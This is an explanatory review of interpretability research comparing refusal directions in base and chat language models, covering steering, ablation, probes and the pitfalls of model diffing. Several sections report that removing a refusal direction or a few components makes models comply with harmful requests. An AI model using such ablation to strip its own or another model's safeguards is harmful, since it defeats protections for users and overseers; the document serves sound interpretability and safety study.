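# Refusal and assistant-persona features in base language models, and what they mean for comparing base and chat models

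## What does it mean to say that post-training added something to a model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text. Developers build one in stages. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer, or with more questions, as if the text came from an exam paper.

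Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, or instruct model, which answers users in dialogue. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example conversations. Preference training then makes higher-rated answers more likely, and reinforcement learning rewards outputs that meet some goal. Some developers end pretraining with midtraining on selected data, which may include instructions and dialogue. The model they label "base" has already learned from that data.

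Chat models write in the voice of an assistant and refuse some requests, typically including requests for bomb-making instructions. These behaviours seem remote from continuing web pages. To find out where they come from, researchers often compare a chat model with its base model and credit the differences to post-training. This approach has practical appeal because post-training takes far less computation than pretraining, so Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect its changes to be limited in scope, and perhaps easier to understand than a whole model. But "post-training added refusal" can mean several different things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

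### Activations, directions and what one can do with them

While a model processes a text it computes long lists of numbers for every token, its activations. Most of the work on refusal looks at one set of these, the residual stream: a vector for each token that passes from layer to layer, with every layer adding its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step at layer ℓ as

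$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here Attn is the attention module, which mainly moves information between tokens, and MLP is a block that transforms the information held at one token. The vector h′ is the stream after attention has added its part. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.)

Many methods assume that a concept can correspond to a direction in this space, so that more of the concept means a longer step along the direction. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples.

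The usual way to find a direction is a difference of means. Researchers take two sets of prompts that differ in one property, record the activations at the same layer and token position, average each set and subtract:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Suppose the stream had only two dimensions, and that harmful requests averaged (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). Then r would be (4, 0). The subtraction removes what the two sets have in common and keeps whatever separates them, including unintended differences such as length or tone.

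Once researchers have a direction, they can read it, add it or remove it. They read it with a probe, a classifier that predicts a property from activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and the simplest version checks whether the projection of h onto r exceeds a threshold. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues also warn against concluding from a failed probe that the information is absent. They recommend training the probe on random labels as a control, since a flexible enough classifier can do well on noise.

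Steering adds the direction while the model runs:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha r$$

α sets the strength of the added vector. In the two-dimensional case, α = 1 moves the harmless average exactly onto the harmful one. If adding the vector makes the model refuse harmless requests, the direction has a causal influence on refusal. The mechanism is still uncertain, because the vector may disturb several features at once or cause refusal through a pathway the model does not normally use.

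Ablation removes the direction by subtracting the projection onto it, where r̂ is r scaled to length one:

$$\tilde h = h - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} h$$

In the small example, this sets the first coordinate to zero for every prompt, which makes the two averages equal. If refusals then stop, they depended on that direction. If they continue, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may also store the same information elsewhere.

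Pretraining corpora contain a lot of text about crime and danger, so it is not very surprising when a probe for harmfulness works on a base model. The probe's success doesn't show whether anything in the model turns the distinction between harmful and harmless text into a refusal.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require the researcher to choose the concept in advance, as a difference of means does. It is a second, smaller network that learns to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, h ≈ Σ zᵢdᵢ, with nearly all the zᵢ at zero. Each entry is called a latent, with activation strength zᵢ on a given token and decoder direction dᵢ. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty λ‖z‖₁ that keeps few latents active at a time. The dictionary has more entries than the stream has dimensions, because models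 appear to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Researchers then look at the texts on which a latent is most active and give it a name, such as "requests for medical advice". The name is an interpretation, and the dictionary depends on how the training went. Latents can duplicate one another, or a specific latent can absorb part of a general one. A crosscoder extends the method to two models, and its training can make a feature that both models share look exclusive to one of them.

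### Model diffing as a subtraction

Minder and colleagues define model diffing as the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's representations and internal algorithms. *Diff Mining* (2026), which introduces a method based on the probabilities that two models assign to tokens, contrasts this with analysing a single model in isolation. Reduced to its simplest form, a diff is

change = measurement on the model studied − measurement on the reference checkpoint

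where the reference checkpoint is the saved model that serves as the starting point. The answer belongs to the pair. Put a checkpoint from after SFT in the place of the base model and the difference covers only the later training stages. Use a base model whose midtraining included dialogue, and whatever it learned from that dialogue sits on both sides and cancels.

Base and chat models also have to be measured in the same way, which is awkward because their training data differs. Chat models are trained on prompts with template tokens, which mark where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. These tokens may be rare or absent in a base model's training data, so part of a measured difference can come from the prompt format.

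Refusal rates in two models can be compared by subtraction, but comparing representations also requires deciding when a direction in one model counts as the same direction in the other. The common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. But a direction can rotate during fine-tuning and still represent the same concept. Barez and colleagues say that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one, so they would treat any "model-exclusive" feature as a hypothesis that needs further validation.

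### New behaviour, new representation, new use

The claim that post-training added refusal may mean that the behaviour is new, so the chat model refuses and the reference checkpoint does not. It may mean that the representation is new, so the chat model's activations carry a concept that the reference checkpoint's lack. Or it may mean that an old representation has a new use. In that case both models carry the concept, but in the chat model it becomes active more often, more strongly or at different points in the text, or it leads to different output. Barez and colleagues' definition of model diffing covers both internal changes, since it includes features exclusive to one model and differences in how two models use a shared feature.

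An invented example shows how these come apart. Three researchers study the same base model and chat model and obtain these numbers:

| Measurement | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of 100 harmful requests | 10 | 90 |
| Refusals of 100 harmless requests after steering with the base model's direction | 70 | 75 |
| Mean activation of a "dangerous request" latent on harmful requests, just before the reply | 1 | 6 |

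The researcher who counted refusals can say that post-training raised the rate by 80 points, but not that it taught the model a concept of harm. She can't even call the behaviour new, since the base model already refused 10% of the time. The researcher who steered has shown that the base model already contained a direction capable of producing refusals, and that the same direction works in the chat model. He can't conclude that post-training did nothing, because without steering the base model still complies nine times in ten. The third researcher has found a latent that both models share and that is six times as active in the chat model at the start of a reply. If it is also equally active in both models on news reports about bombings, her evidence suggests that the chat model applies an existing concept in a new place, when it begins to answer. Until she intervenes on the latent, though,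 she has shown only that it correlates with refusal.

Suppose instead that both models refuse 90 requests in 100, but the base model's refusal direction has no effect in the chat model, whose own refusal direction is nearly at right angles to it. Comparing refusal rates would show no change, even though post-training may have rebuilt the mechanism that produces refusals.

Whether a behaviour seems new or only more frequent depends on how finely one measures. A response with a probability of one in a thousand will probably not appear in a hundred samples, so it will look new if training raises that probability to one in ten. *Diff Mining* starts from the premise that small shifts in token probabilities can reveal changes that are not apparent in the text a model produces.

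Reasoning may be a case outside refusal where post-training teaches a new use of existing mechanisms. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) studies thinking models, which developers train to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. It hypothesizes that this training may teach a model when to use reasoning mechanisms, and not the mechanisms themselves. To test this, it builds the hypothesized difference between the base and thinking models from interpretable parts, adds it to the base model and measures how much of the thinking model's performance this recovers. Many researchers suspect that fine-tuning in general mostly repurposes what the base model already has, but Minder and colleagues, reviewing earlier diffing studies, wrote in 2025 that conclusive evidence for this was still missing.

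### The refusal direction

Refusal became a standard test case because of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, removing one direction from the residual stream prevented the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding that direction made it refuse harmless ones.

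*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a forum preview from April 2024, describes how the team first looked for a circuit, meaning the specific components that together compute a refusal. They found a rough outline but learned little from it, so they studied features instead. They ran each model on equal numbers of harmful and harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream at the last token, and calculated the difference between the two sets' mean activations at every layer. From these candidate directions, they kept the one whose ablation worked best on a validation set.

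In the preview's experiments, the team ablated the direction at every layer and token on 100 harmful instructions, and added it at a single layer on 128 harmless ones. One steered model declined to list five books about machine learning, saying that such a list would be unethical. The team counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and for the harmful instructions a separate classifier judged whether the output was safe. Matching stock phrases measures wording, which is a weakness when comparing two models that tend to phrase their answers differently.

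The result is useful for model diffing because researchers can compute the same kind of vector in two models, compare the vectors by cosine similarity, and measure how each affects refusal. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the refusal direction this way to study how compression affects refusal, and scores each candidate vector on the effects of both removing it and adding it.

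The vector's meaning is less certain. Arditi and colleagues called it the refusal direction for convenience and noted in the preview that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, later distinguished a harmfulness direction at the instruction from a refusal direction at the tokens after it. So if a study finds "the refusal direction" in a base model, it matters a good deal which of these it has found.

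The refusal direction is also not unique. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a multi-dimensional cone of directions that all control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and finds typical cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6 between them. Yet steering with any of them leads to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too much. Since directions within a single model can differ this much and still have similar effects, a cosine similarity of 0.5 between a base model's direction and a chat model's is weak evidence that post-training replaced anything, especially if the two directions come from different prompts.

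In a footnote to the preview on why the search for a circuit had yielded so little, the team cited research suggesting that fine-tuning refines existing circuits rather than creating new ones. They then called refusal "a behavior developed exclusively during fine-tuning, rather than pre-training". Together, these claims imply that refusal is a new behaviour that uses existing circuits. The team gave no measurements of base models to support this. In an appendix to the full paper, Arditi and colleagues examined four base models, found the refusal direction already there and suggested that fine-tuning had repurposed it.

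Later work tested both parts of the footnote. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a forum post from September 2024, reports that base models also refuse harmful requests, but less often than chat models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds that post-training changes the refusal direction, and that the base model's direction generally steers the chat model poorly.

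## Do base models refuse harmful requests, and does the chat model's refusal direction work in them?

In their appendix on base models, Arditi and colleagues wrote that "base models do not refuse harmful requests". They ran each base model on harmful and harmless prompts and computed the cosine similarity between its activations and the matching chat model's refusal direction. The similarity was high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. This measurement shows neither how often base models refuse nor whether the direction affects their behavior. Connor Kissane and colleagues tested both in *Base LLMs refuse too*, the first detailed study of refusal in base models, by counting refusals and then adding and removing refusal directions.

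### How often base models refuse

Kissane and colleagues tested three pairs of base and chat models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B and its Chat version, Gemma 2 9B and its instruction-tuned version, and LLaMA 1 7B and Vicuna 7B v1.1, which was built on it. (B stands for billion parameters.) They gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and used greedy decoding, in which the model always continues with its most probable next token. They counted refusals much as Arditi and colleagues did, by matching stock phrases, here at the start of the answer. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

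The 48% refusal rate on harmful requests is more informative alongside the 3% rate on harmless ones, because a base model that wrote "I'm sorry" after any question would refuse harmless requests too. The team also used greedy decoding, so they didn't find these refusals by sampling until a rare one turned up. But this measure is coarse, since it may well record no refusal for a request that the model would refuse in 40 of 100 random samples.

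The behavioural finding was not entirely new, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledged in a later edit to their post. Three months before the post, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) had tested two base models on 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 judged 68.6% of the outputs from Llama-2-7B and 85.4% of those from Gemma-7B to be harmful. The rest could include nonsense and answers that missed the point as well as refusals, but Kissane and colleagues say, citing correspondence with the author, that these base models did refuse. They describe their main contributions as the steering results and the comparison between models from before and after ChatGPT.

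Matching opening phrases can overcount or undercount refusals. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) scored the same responses to unsafe prompts in two ways: phrase matching found 53.5% refusals, and a classifier that reads the whole response found 97.5%. Those responses came from a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right, so the gap may differ in size for the models here. But an undercount would probably affect base models more than chat models, whose refusals are very uniform. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". If base models vary their wording more, the true gap between base and chat models is smaller than the measured gap between 48% and 90%. Kissane and colleagues expected to miss some refusals for this reason, and also checked completions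 by hand.

The scoring may also overcount refusals. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* used the same kind of scoring, and its list of refusal phrases includes "I don't", so a base model that answers "I don't know", as a forum user might, would count as refusing. The low rate on harmless requests makes this less worrying but doesn't rule it out, since people on the internet may say they don't know more often about explosives than about cakes.

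The prompt format may also affect the refusal rate. Qwen's base model worked with the unmodified chat template. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense, so the team added colons to the template and changed the label of the model's turn from "model" to "assistant". For LLaMA 1, they kept Vicuna's user and assistant labels but dropped its system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite AI assistant, because the base model might have picked up the behaviour from that description. All three prompts still presented the reply as an assistant's turn. The 48% rate therefore applies to base models continuing a dialogue with an assistant, and might differ for a bare instruction. Gemma's base and chat models also received slightly different prompts.

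Kissane and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact rates, because small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output considerably. According to a later comment under the post, for example, adding Vicuna's system prompt raised refusals in Pythia 12B, an older base model, from 13% to 100%.

### Steering and ablation in Qwen and Gemma

In the second half of the study, the team used 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to compute one refusal direction from each base model and another from its chat model. They tried both directions in the base model. Using the chat model's direction there is called backward transfer. They steered and ablated as Arditi and colleagues did, with an adjustable strength for the added vector.

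Adding either direction raised the refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%. It also made the base models refuse harmless requests from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. The base-derived and chat-derived directions led to slightly different wording. Ablating (removing) either direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests in Qwen and Gemma. The team concluded that these two base models already use the same refusal representation as their chat models, and that fine-tuning reinforces it.

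The steering result gives this conclusion only limited support. If adding a vector produces a refusal, the base model's later layers can turn that vector into refusing text, but its earlier layers may never produce the vector themselves. In the two-dimensional stream from before, with the refusal direction (4, 0), suppose that a base model's activations average (0, 2) on both harmful and harmless requests, with no component along the refusal direction. Adding the vector moves the average to (4, 2), and the model will refuse if later layers respond to the first coordinate. Ablation leaves (0, 2) unchanged. So when ablation does stop refusals, the base model's own activations must have had a component along the direction, and the refusals must have depended on it.

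The steering result is even harder to interpret when the vector comes from the chat model, because the vector carries the outcome of that model's processing of harmful requests. The two models share most of their training, so the base model's later layers may well respond to that outcome even if its earlier layers compute something different.

Qi and colleagues reduced harmful outputs from base models without changing their activations, by fixing the first words of the reply. When the reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful outputs fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in the Llama-2-7B base model, and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma-7B. They consider this unsurprising, since text that starts with a refusal usually continues as one, and a model can learn this pattern in pretraining. A steering vector might only make such an opening likely, with ordinary text prediction producing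 the rest. In that case, the steering experiment would show that base models tend to complete refusals, but not that they have a mechanism for deciding when to refuse.

The adjustable strength matters too, because it can hide a poor match between the two models' directions. Suppose the base model's direction b̂ and the chat model's direction ĉ, both of length one, have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding ĉ at double strength then supplies a full unit along b̂, together with a sideways push. Ablation can't compensate in this way. Once ĉ is gone, the part of b̂ that remains has length

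$$\left\|\hat b - (\hat c^{\top}\hat b)\,\hat c\right\| = \sqrt{1 - 0.5^2} \approx 0.87$$

so 87% of the base model's own direction would survive. If removing the chat model's direction nonetheless stops the base model's refusals, as it did in Qwen and Gemma, then either the two directions overlap far more than this, or the part they share is the part that matters for refusal. For the question of whether a base model uses the chat model's direction, this is the strongest result in the study.

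Ablation results can also mislead. Removing a direction everywhere may damage the output in general, and a scorer that looks for "I cannot" will count garbled text as a non-refusal. It will also miss refusals in unusual words, and *The Tokens Strike Back* warns that a drop in stock refusal openings can overstate the drop in refusals. Kissane and colleagues read and published completions, which reduces this worry, but they don't report a comparison with random directions, which would reduce it further. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) ran that control for steering in chat models, adding random vectors to check that the rise in refusals depended on the specific direction.

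Even a clean ablation leaves open whether the direction stands for harm or for refusal, as it does in chat models.

### Why LLaMA 1 is different

Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 both came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their pretraining data may contain ChatGPT's refusals. The team included LLaMA 1 because its web data predates ChatGPT. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, so the 48% average across the three models would change little without it.

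LLaMA 1's refusals were often short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralising. Steering with either model's refusal direction worked on both harmful and harmless requests, but LLaMA 1's own direction often produced what the team calls an "incompetent refusal", in which the model says it doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out. Ablating either direction from LLaMA 1 made no significant difference to how often it refused, although ablating Vicuna's direction from Vicuna worked as it had in other chat models.

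This resembles the case of the activations at (0, 2). The chat model's direction can make LLaMA 1 refuse, but LLaMA 1's refusals without steering don't seem to depend on it. Someone who ran only the steering experiment would have grouped LLaMA 1 with Qwen and Gemma.

Ablation may have failed because LLaMA 1's refusals run along several directions. Or they may have their own "incompetent refusal" direction, which, as the team suggests, researchers would have to extract from different data. Contrasting harmful and harmless instructions is better suited to finding a response to danger than to finding whatever makes a model write that it doesn't know how. Still, the two may be related. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* starts from the hypothesis that refusals due to lack of knowledge and those due to safety share a component. It tests in chat models whether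 a probe trained on one kind detects the other. A shared component would explain why a vector computed from harmful requests can make LLaMA 1 write that it doesn't know how to do something.

The study can't establish whether ChatGPT caused the difference, because LLaMA 1 was the only model of its period in the sample and was also less capable. Some of its completions just repeated the instruction. Kissane and colleagues mention ChatGPT, lower capability and changes in pretraining methods as possible explanations, but don't choose between them.

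For model diffing, it matters whether "I don't know how to do that" counts as a refusal. A safety benchmark may reasonably count it, since the user gets no instructions, just as when a model declines on principle. But a base model that often gives this answer provides little evidence that the chat model's tendency to decline on principle existed before post-training. A study that counts both kinds of response as refusals will therefore underestimate how much post-training contributed to that tendency.

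### Newer base models

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms the behavioural finding in several newer models. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) report the most careful count in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They tested the base version of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, on XSTest, a benchmark of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 similarly worded safe ones. They used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels instead of a chat template, sampled eight replies to each prompt, and used a classifier to assess each full reply. Olmo refused 56.3% of the unsafe prompts and 5.5% of the safe ones. It refused to explain how to commit a massacre in all eight samples, but never refused to explain how to kill a Python process. A model that reacted only to alarming words would have refused far more of the safe prompts, because they contain so many of those words.

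The classifier judged harmfulness separately from refusal. It labelled 62% of Olmo's non-refusals to unsafe prompts as harmful. The other 38% were neither refusals nor harmful, so a base model's refusal and compliance rates shouldn't be assumed to add up to 100%.

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three more base models on harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and found refusal rates between 16% and 48%. Two of these models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, refused only 0.8% and 5.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* also reports a refusal rate for Llama-3.1-8B, measured by phrase matching on 100 prompts.

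| Base model | Harmful requests from | Refused | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B, LLaMA 1 7B (average) | JailbreakBench | 48% | Kissane and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 21% | *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* |
| Llama-3-8B | BeaverTails | 48% | Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | BeaverTails | 35% | Yu and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | BeaverTails | 16% | Yu and colleagues |
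| Olmo-3-7B | XSTest | 56% | Wang and colleagues |

These refusal rates can't be used to rank the models. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are neighbouring releases of the same size, but one study found more than twice the refusal rate of the other, using different requests and scoring. Mistral's low rate may also partly reflect the prompt format. In a later experiment, Yu and colleagues replaced the base model with its instruction-tuned version because the base model did not reliably follow the instruction format. All the models in the table are also fairly small, with nine billion parameters or fewer.

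There is less evidence about what produces the refusals. Yu and colleagues searched each of their base models for a small set of components, under 1% of the total, that accounts for refusal. With these components removed, the models almost stopped refusing harmful prompts, including prompts from datasets not used in the search. Removing the same number of random components did much less to make the models' answers harmful. This shows that refusal in these base models can depend on a small part of the network. But the search was optimised to find components whose removal makes the model comply, so the result is weaker evidence than ablating a direction computed without reference to that outcome. Repeated searches on the same checkpoint also returned sets with only 26% overlap, so no single set can be called the refusal mechanism.

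*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) studied pairs of Qwen3 base and instruct models. It found individual units that already largely separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base model, but these units activate at different token positions than they do in the instruct model.

The closest parallel to LLaMA 1 is Llama-3.1-8B, a much later model in the same family. When *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* added the base model's own refusal direction to its activations, refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 59%. Ablating the direction lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%. As in LLaMA 1, steering worked and ablation had little effect. This model dates from 2024, after ChatGPT's release, so the absence of ChatGPT's refusals from LLaMA 1's training data can't explain the pattern in general. However, this experiment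 used the base model's own direction, and none of the newer studies discussed here put a chat model's refusal direction into a base model. The evidence on backward transfer therefore still comes from Kissane and colleagues, who found that ablation worked in two of their three pairs. The larger of those two base models has nine billion parameters.

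## Is the chat model's refusal direction inherited or rebuilt?

Forward transfer reverses Kissane and colleagues' experiment by computing a refusal direction in the base model and testing it in the chat model. If post-training only strengthened the base model's refusal mechanism, the base model's direction should control the chat model's refusals too. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* reports tests of this in three model families and concludes that the transfer mostly failed. This seems to conflict with Kissane and colleagues' view that fine-tuning reinforces an existing representation, even though two pairs of models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, appear in both studies.

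### Truthfulness directions carry over

Fine-tuning may lower the cosine similarity between a base direction and a chat direction simply by rotating the whole activation space, which moves every concept. The team's results on truthfulness make this explanation less likely for Llama-3.1-8B.

They took the difference between the mean activations on true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and false ones, such as "The city of Paris is in China", in three models: the base model, an SFT-only model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The three directions were very similar. When they used the base model's direction as a probe in the Instruct model, its accuracy was within four percentage points of the Instruct model's own probe on all six test sets.

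The direction also worked for steering. The team asked each model whether a statement was true, and measured how far the added vector moved its answer. For false statements, the score was

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\tilde P - P}{1 - P}$$

where P is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" before steering, and P̃ is the same quantity afterwards. A model that moves from −0.8 to 0.64 covers 1.44 of a possible 1.8 and scores 0.8. In the Instruct model, the base model's direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90, and never differed from the model's own direction by more than 0.04.

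So a direction can stay almost unchanged through post-training, and these methods can detect when it does. But the base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with the refusal directions of both post-trained models.

### The refusal experiment

For refusal, the team computed each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and tested it on 100 of each.

| Model | Direction taken from | Harmful requests refused, before → after ablation | Harmless requests refused, before → after addition |
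|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 21% → 17% | 1% → 59% |
| SFT | SFT | 99% → 79% | 1% → 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% → 99% | 1% → 85% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 98% → 1% | 0% → 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 98% → 36% | 0% → 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 98% → 95% | 0% → 8% |

The Instruct model's results are the main evidence that post-training rebuilt the direction. Its own direction controls refusal almost completely, while the base model's direction has almost no effect. In the SFT model, however, adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, more than the base model did.

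The team call this case abnormal. They suggest that the SFT model is more prone to refuse, and that preference training may have reduced this tendency in the Instruct model. There is little support for the second idea in the table, since the SFT model's direction made the Instruct model refuse 98% of harmless requests. The Instruct model is hard to push towards refusal with the base model's vector, but not in general.

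The SFT and Instruct models also come from separate training runs on Meta's base model, not successive stages of one run. The research institute Ai2 trained the SFT model, Tulu 3, on its own data, and Meta trained the Instruct model. A difference between the two could therefore come from the data as easily as from preference training.

The table also shows that removing the Tulu direction from Meta's Instruct model cut refusals from 98% to 36%, although different developers had post-trained the two models separately from the same base. If each had built its refusal direction from scratch, this much overlap would be surprising in a space with thousands of dimensions. More likely, both developers' training drew on something already in the base model that the direction computed from the base model failed to capture. This is an inference from one pair of models, and similar training data may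 account for some of the overlap.

### Was it the base model's refusal direction?

Ablating the base model's direction barely changed refusals in the base model itself, so there was little reason to expect it to do more in the Instruct model. Its failure there could mean that post-training changed the mechanism, or that the team never found the direction that the base model's refusals depend on.

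The refusal direction is harder to find in a base model. The usual procedure chooses among candidate vectors by how well ablating them works on a validation set. If that set holds 32 harmful prompts, a model that refuses 21% of them refuses about seven, and one or two answers can decide which candidate is chosen. The base model also doesn't refuse most of the harmful prompts whose activations are averaged to compute the candidates, so the average may represent dangerous subject matter much more than refusal.

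Differences in token position add to this problem. For Llama-3.1-8B, the selection procedure chose layer 11 in all three models but a different token position in each. It chose the fourth token from the end of the prompt in the base model, the second from the end in the SFT model, and the last in the Instruct model. The base model's prompt ended with a line break, the word "Assistant" and a colon. If each of these is one token, the fourth from the end is the last token of the user's request. The Instruct model's direction came from the end of its chat template, after the request.

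*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) found that chat models' activations at the last token of the instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, even if the model answers it, while those at the last template token cluster by whether the model will refuse. The low cosine similarity in Llama may therefore partly come from comparing the base model's representation of harm with the Instruct model's representation of refusal.

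The truthfulness experiment avoided this problem by using the same layer, final token and plain-text format in every model. The truthfulness direction was stable and the refusal direction changed, but the measurements were also closely matched across models for truthfulness and only loosely matched for refusal.

Qwen and Gemma provide a partial check, because in both pairs the procedure chose the same layer and the last token for the base and chat models. In Qwen, ablating the base model's direction reduced the chat model's refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, compared with 4% for the chat model's own direction. Adding the base model's direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 3% to only 27%, compared with 68% for the chat model's own. The base direction therefore transferred fairly well under ablation, although the team count Qwen as a failure of transfer. In Gemma, ablation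 lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 87%, and addition raised refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 9%.

Position can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma's directions came from matching positions. The prompts differed between Gemma's base and chat models, much as they did for Kissane and colleagues. Qwen's prompts matched more closely, and its direction transferred best. This is at most a hint that matching prompts help transfer, because there are only three model pairs and they also differ in size and training.

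### Low similarity and shared effects

Even a well-measured cosine similarity says little about what two directions do. Suppose that later layers produce a refusal in proportion to the first of three coordinates, and that the base direction is b = (1, 3, 0) and the chat direction c = (1, 0, 3). Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{b \cdot c}{\|b\|\,\|c\|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.1$$

Adding either vector raises the first coordinate by 1, so they promote refusal equally well. Suppose the chat model's activation on a harmful request is (1, 0, 3). Ablating c leaves (0, 0, 0), and the refusal disappears. Ablating b leaves (0.9, −0.3, 3), which lowers the first coordinate by only a tenth. Similarly, adding the base direction could make the SFT model refuse, but ablating that direction changed nothing.

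Addition has another weakness as a test of transfer. The team added each vector at its original length, and a difference of means is short if a model represents the two groups of prompts similarly. A base vector could therefore point in a useful direction but be too weak to cause a refusal in the Instruct model. Kissane and colleagues adjusted the strength. Ablation avoids the problem because it uses only the vector's direction.

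The same difference between adding and ablating a direction occurs within a single chat model, where all the directions come from the same weights. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports results for 11 directions in Gemma-2-9B-it. Adding any of them made the model refuse at least 93% of harmless prompts, but ablating any one stopped at most 14% of its refusals of harmful prompts. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all the categories stopped 81%.

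The paper also describes a safety direction whose ablation suppressed most safety-related refusals, so the exact size of the failure is uncertain. But the result for the mixed direction suggests that a vector computed from a narrow set of prompts can be good for inducing refusal but poor for removing it. If a base model's vector behaves this way in a chat model, that alone doesn't show that post-training replaced the mechanism. None of these studies computed a mixed direction in a base model, where it might capture the "incompetent refusals" that LLaMA 1 produced.

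The same team used a sparse autoencoder and found a small core of latents that many kinds of refusal share, along with latents tied to particular styles or subjects. Refusal directions can differ because they combine the same latents in different proportions. A base model's refusal direction may differ from its chat model's for the same reason, although the team studied only chat models and made no claim about base models.

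### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao and colleagues also separated harm from refusal with an intervention. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made chat models refuse harmless instructions, so the refusals alone didn't distinguish the two directions. The team then appended a question asking whether the user's prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from the correct "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

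The first direction thus changed the model's judgment of the request, but the second one's effect is less clear. A reader of a forum summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that "No" answers the question rather than refusing to answer it. The team replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting the words the model has learned to use when refusing.

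If chat models use separate directions for recognizing harm and starting a refusal, that would help explain part of the disagreement about base models. Post-training teaches a model standard refusal phrases and a template after which to produce them. A direction for starting those phrases at the end of the template would look new in the chat model even if the model inherited its recognition of harm. Consistent with this, chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the instruction were missing. These experiments used only chat models, so they don't show that base models have the same two directions.

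Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, applied a similar distinction to the training of Olmo-3-7B. The base and chat models' directions, computed from the same contrast, had a cosine similarity of 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. Noise doesn't explain the low similarity, because each model's direction was almost the same in both halves of a split of the prompts, with a reliability of 0.99. The similarity exceeds the chance threshold of 0.07, so the base model has a weak precursor of the chat model's direction. Across 13 checkpoints from late pretraining, the precursor settled into its final form but came no closer to the chat model's direction.

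The paper calls the chat model's refusal direction a fresh post-training construction, and contrasts its similarity of 0.155 with 0.999 for a set of directions that represent moral content. But 0.999 describes how those moral directions settled during pretraining. Their similarity between the base model and the SFT model was 0.757, which is the fairer comparison and still leaves a large gap. SFT therefore moved the moral directions by around 40 degrees, so not all of the change in the refusal direction is specific to refusal.

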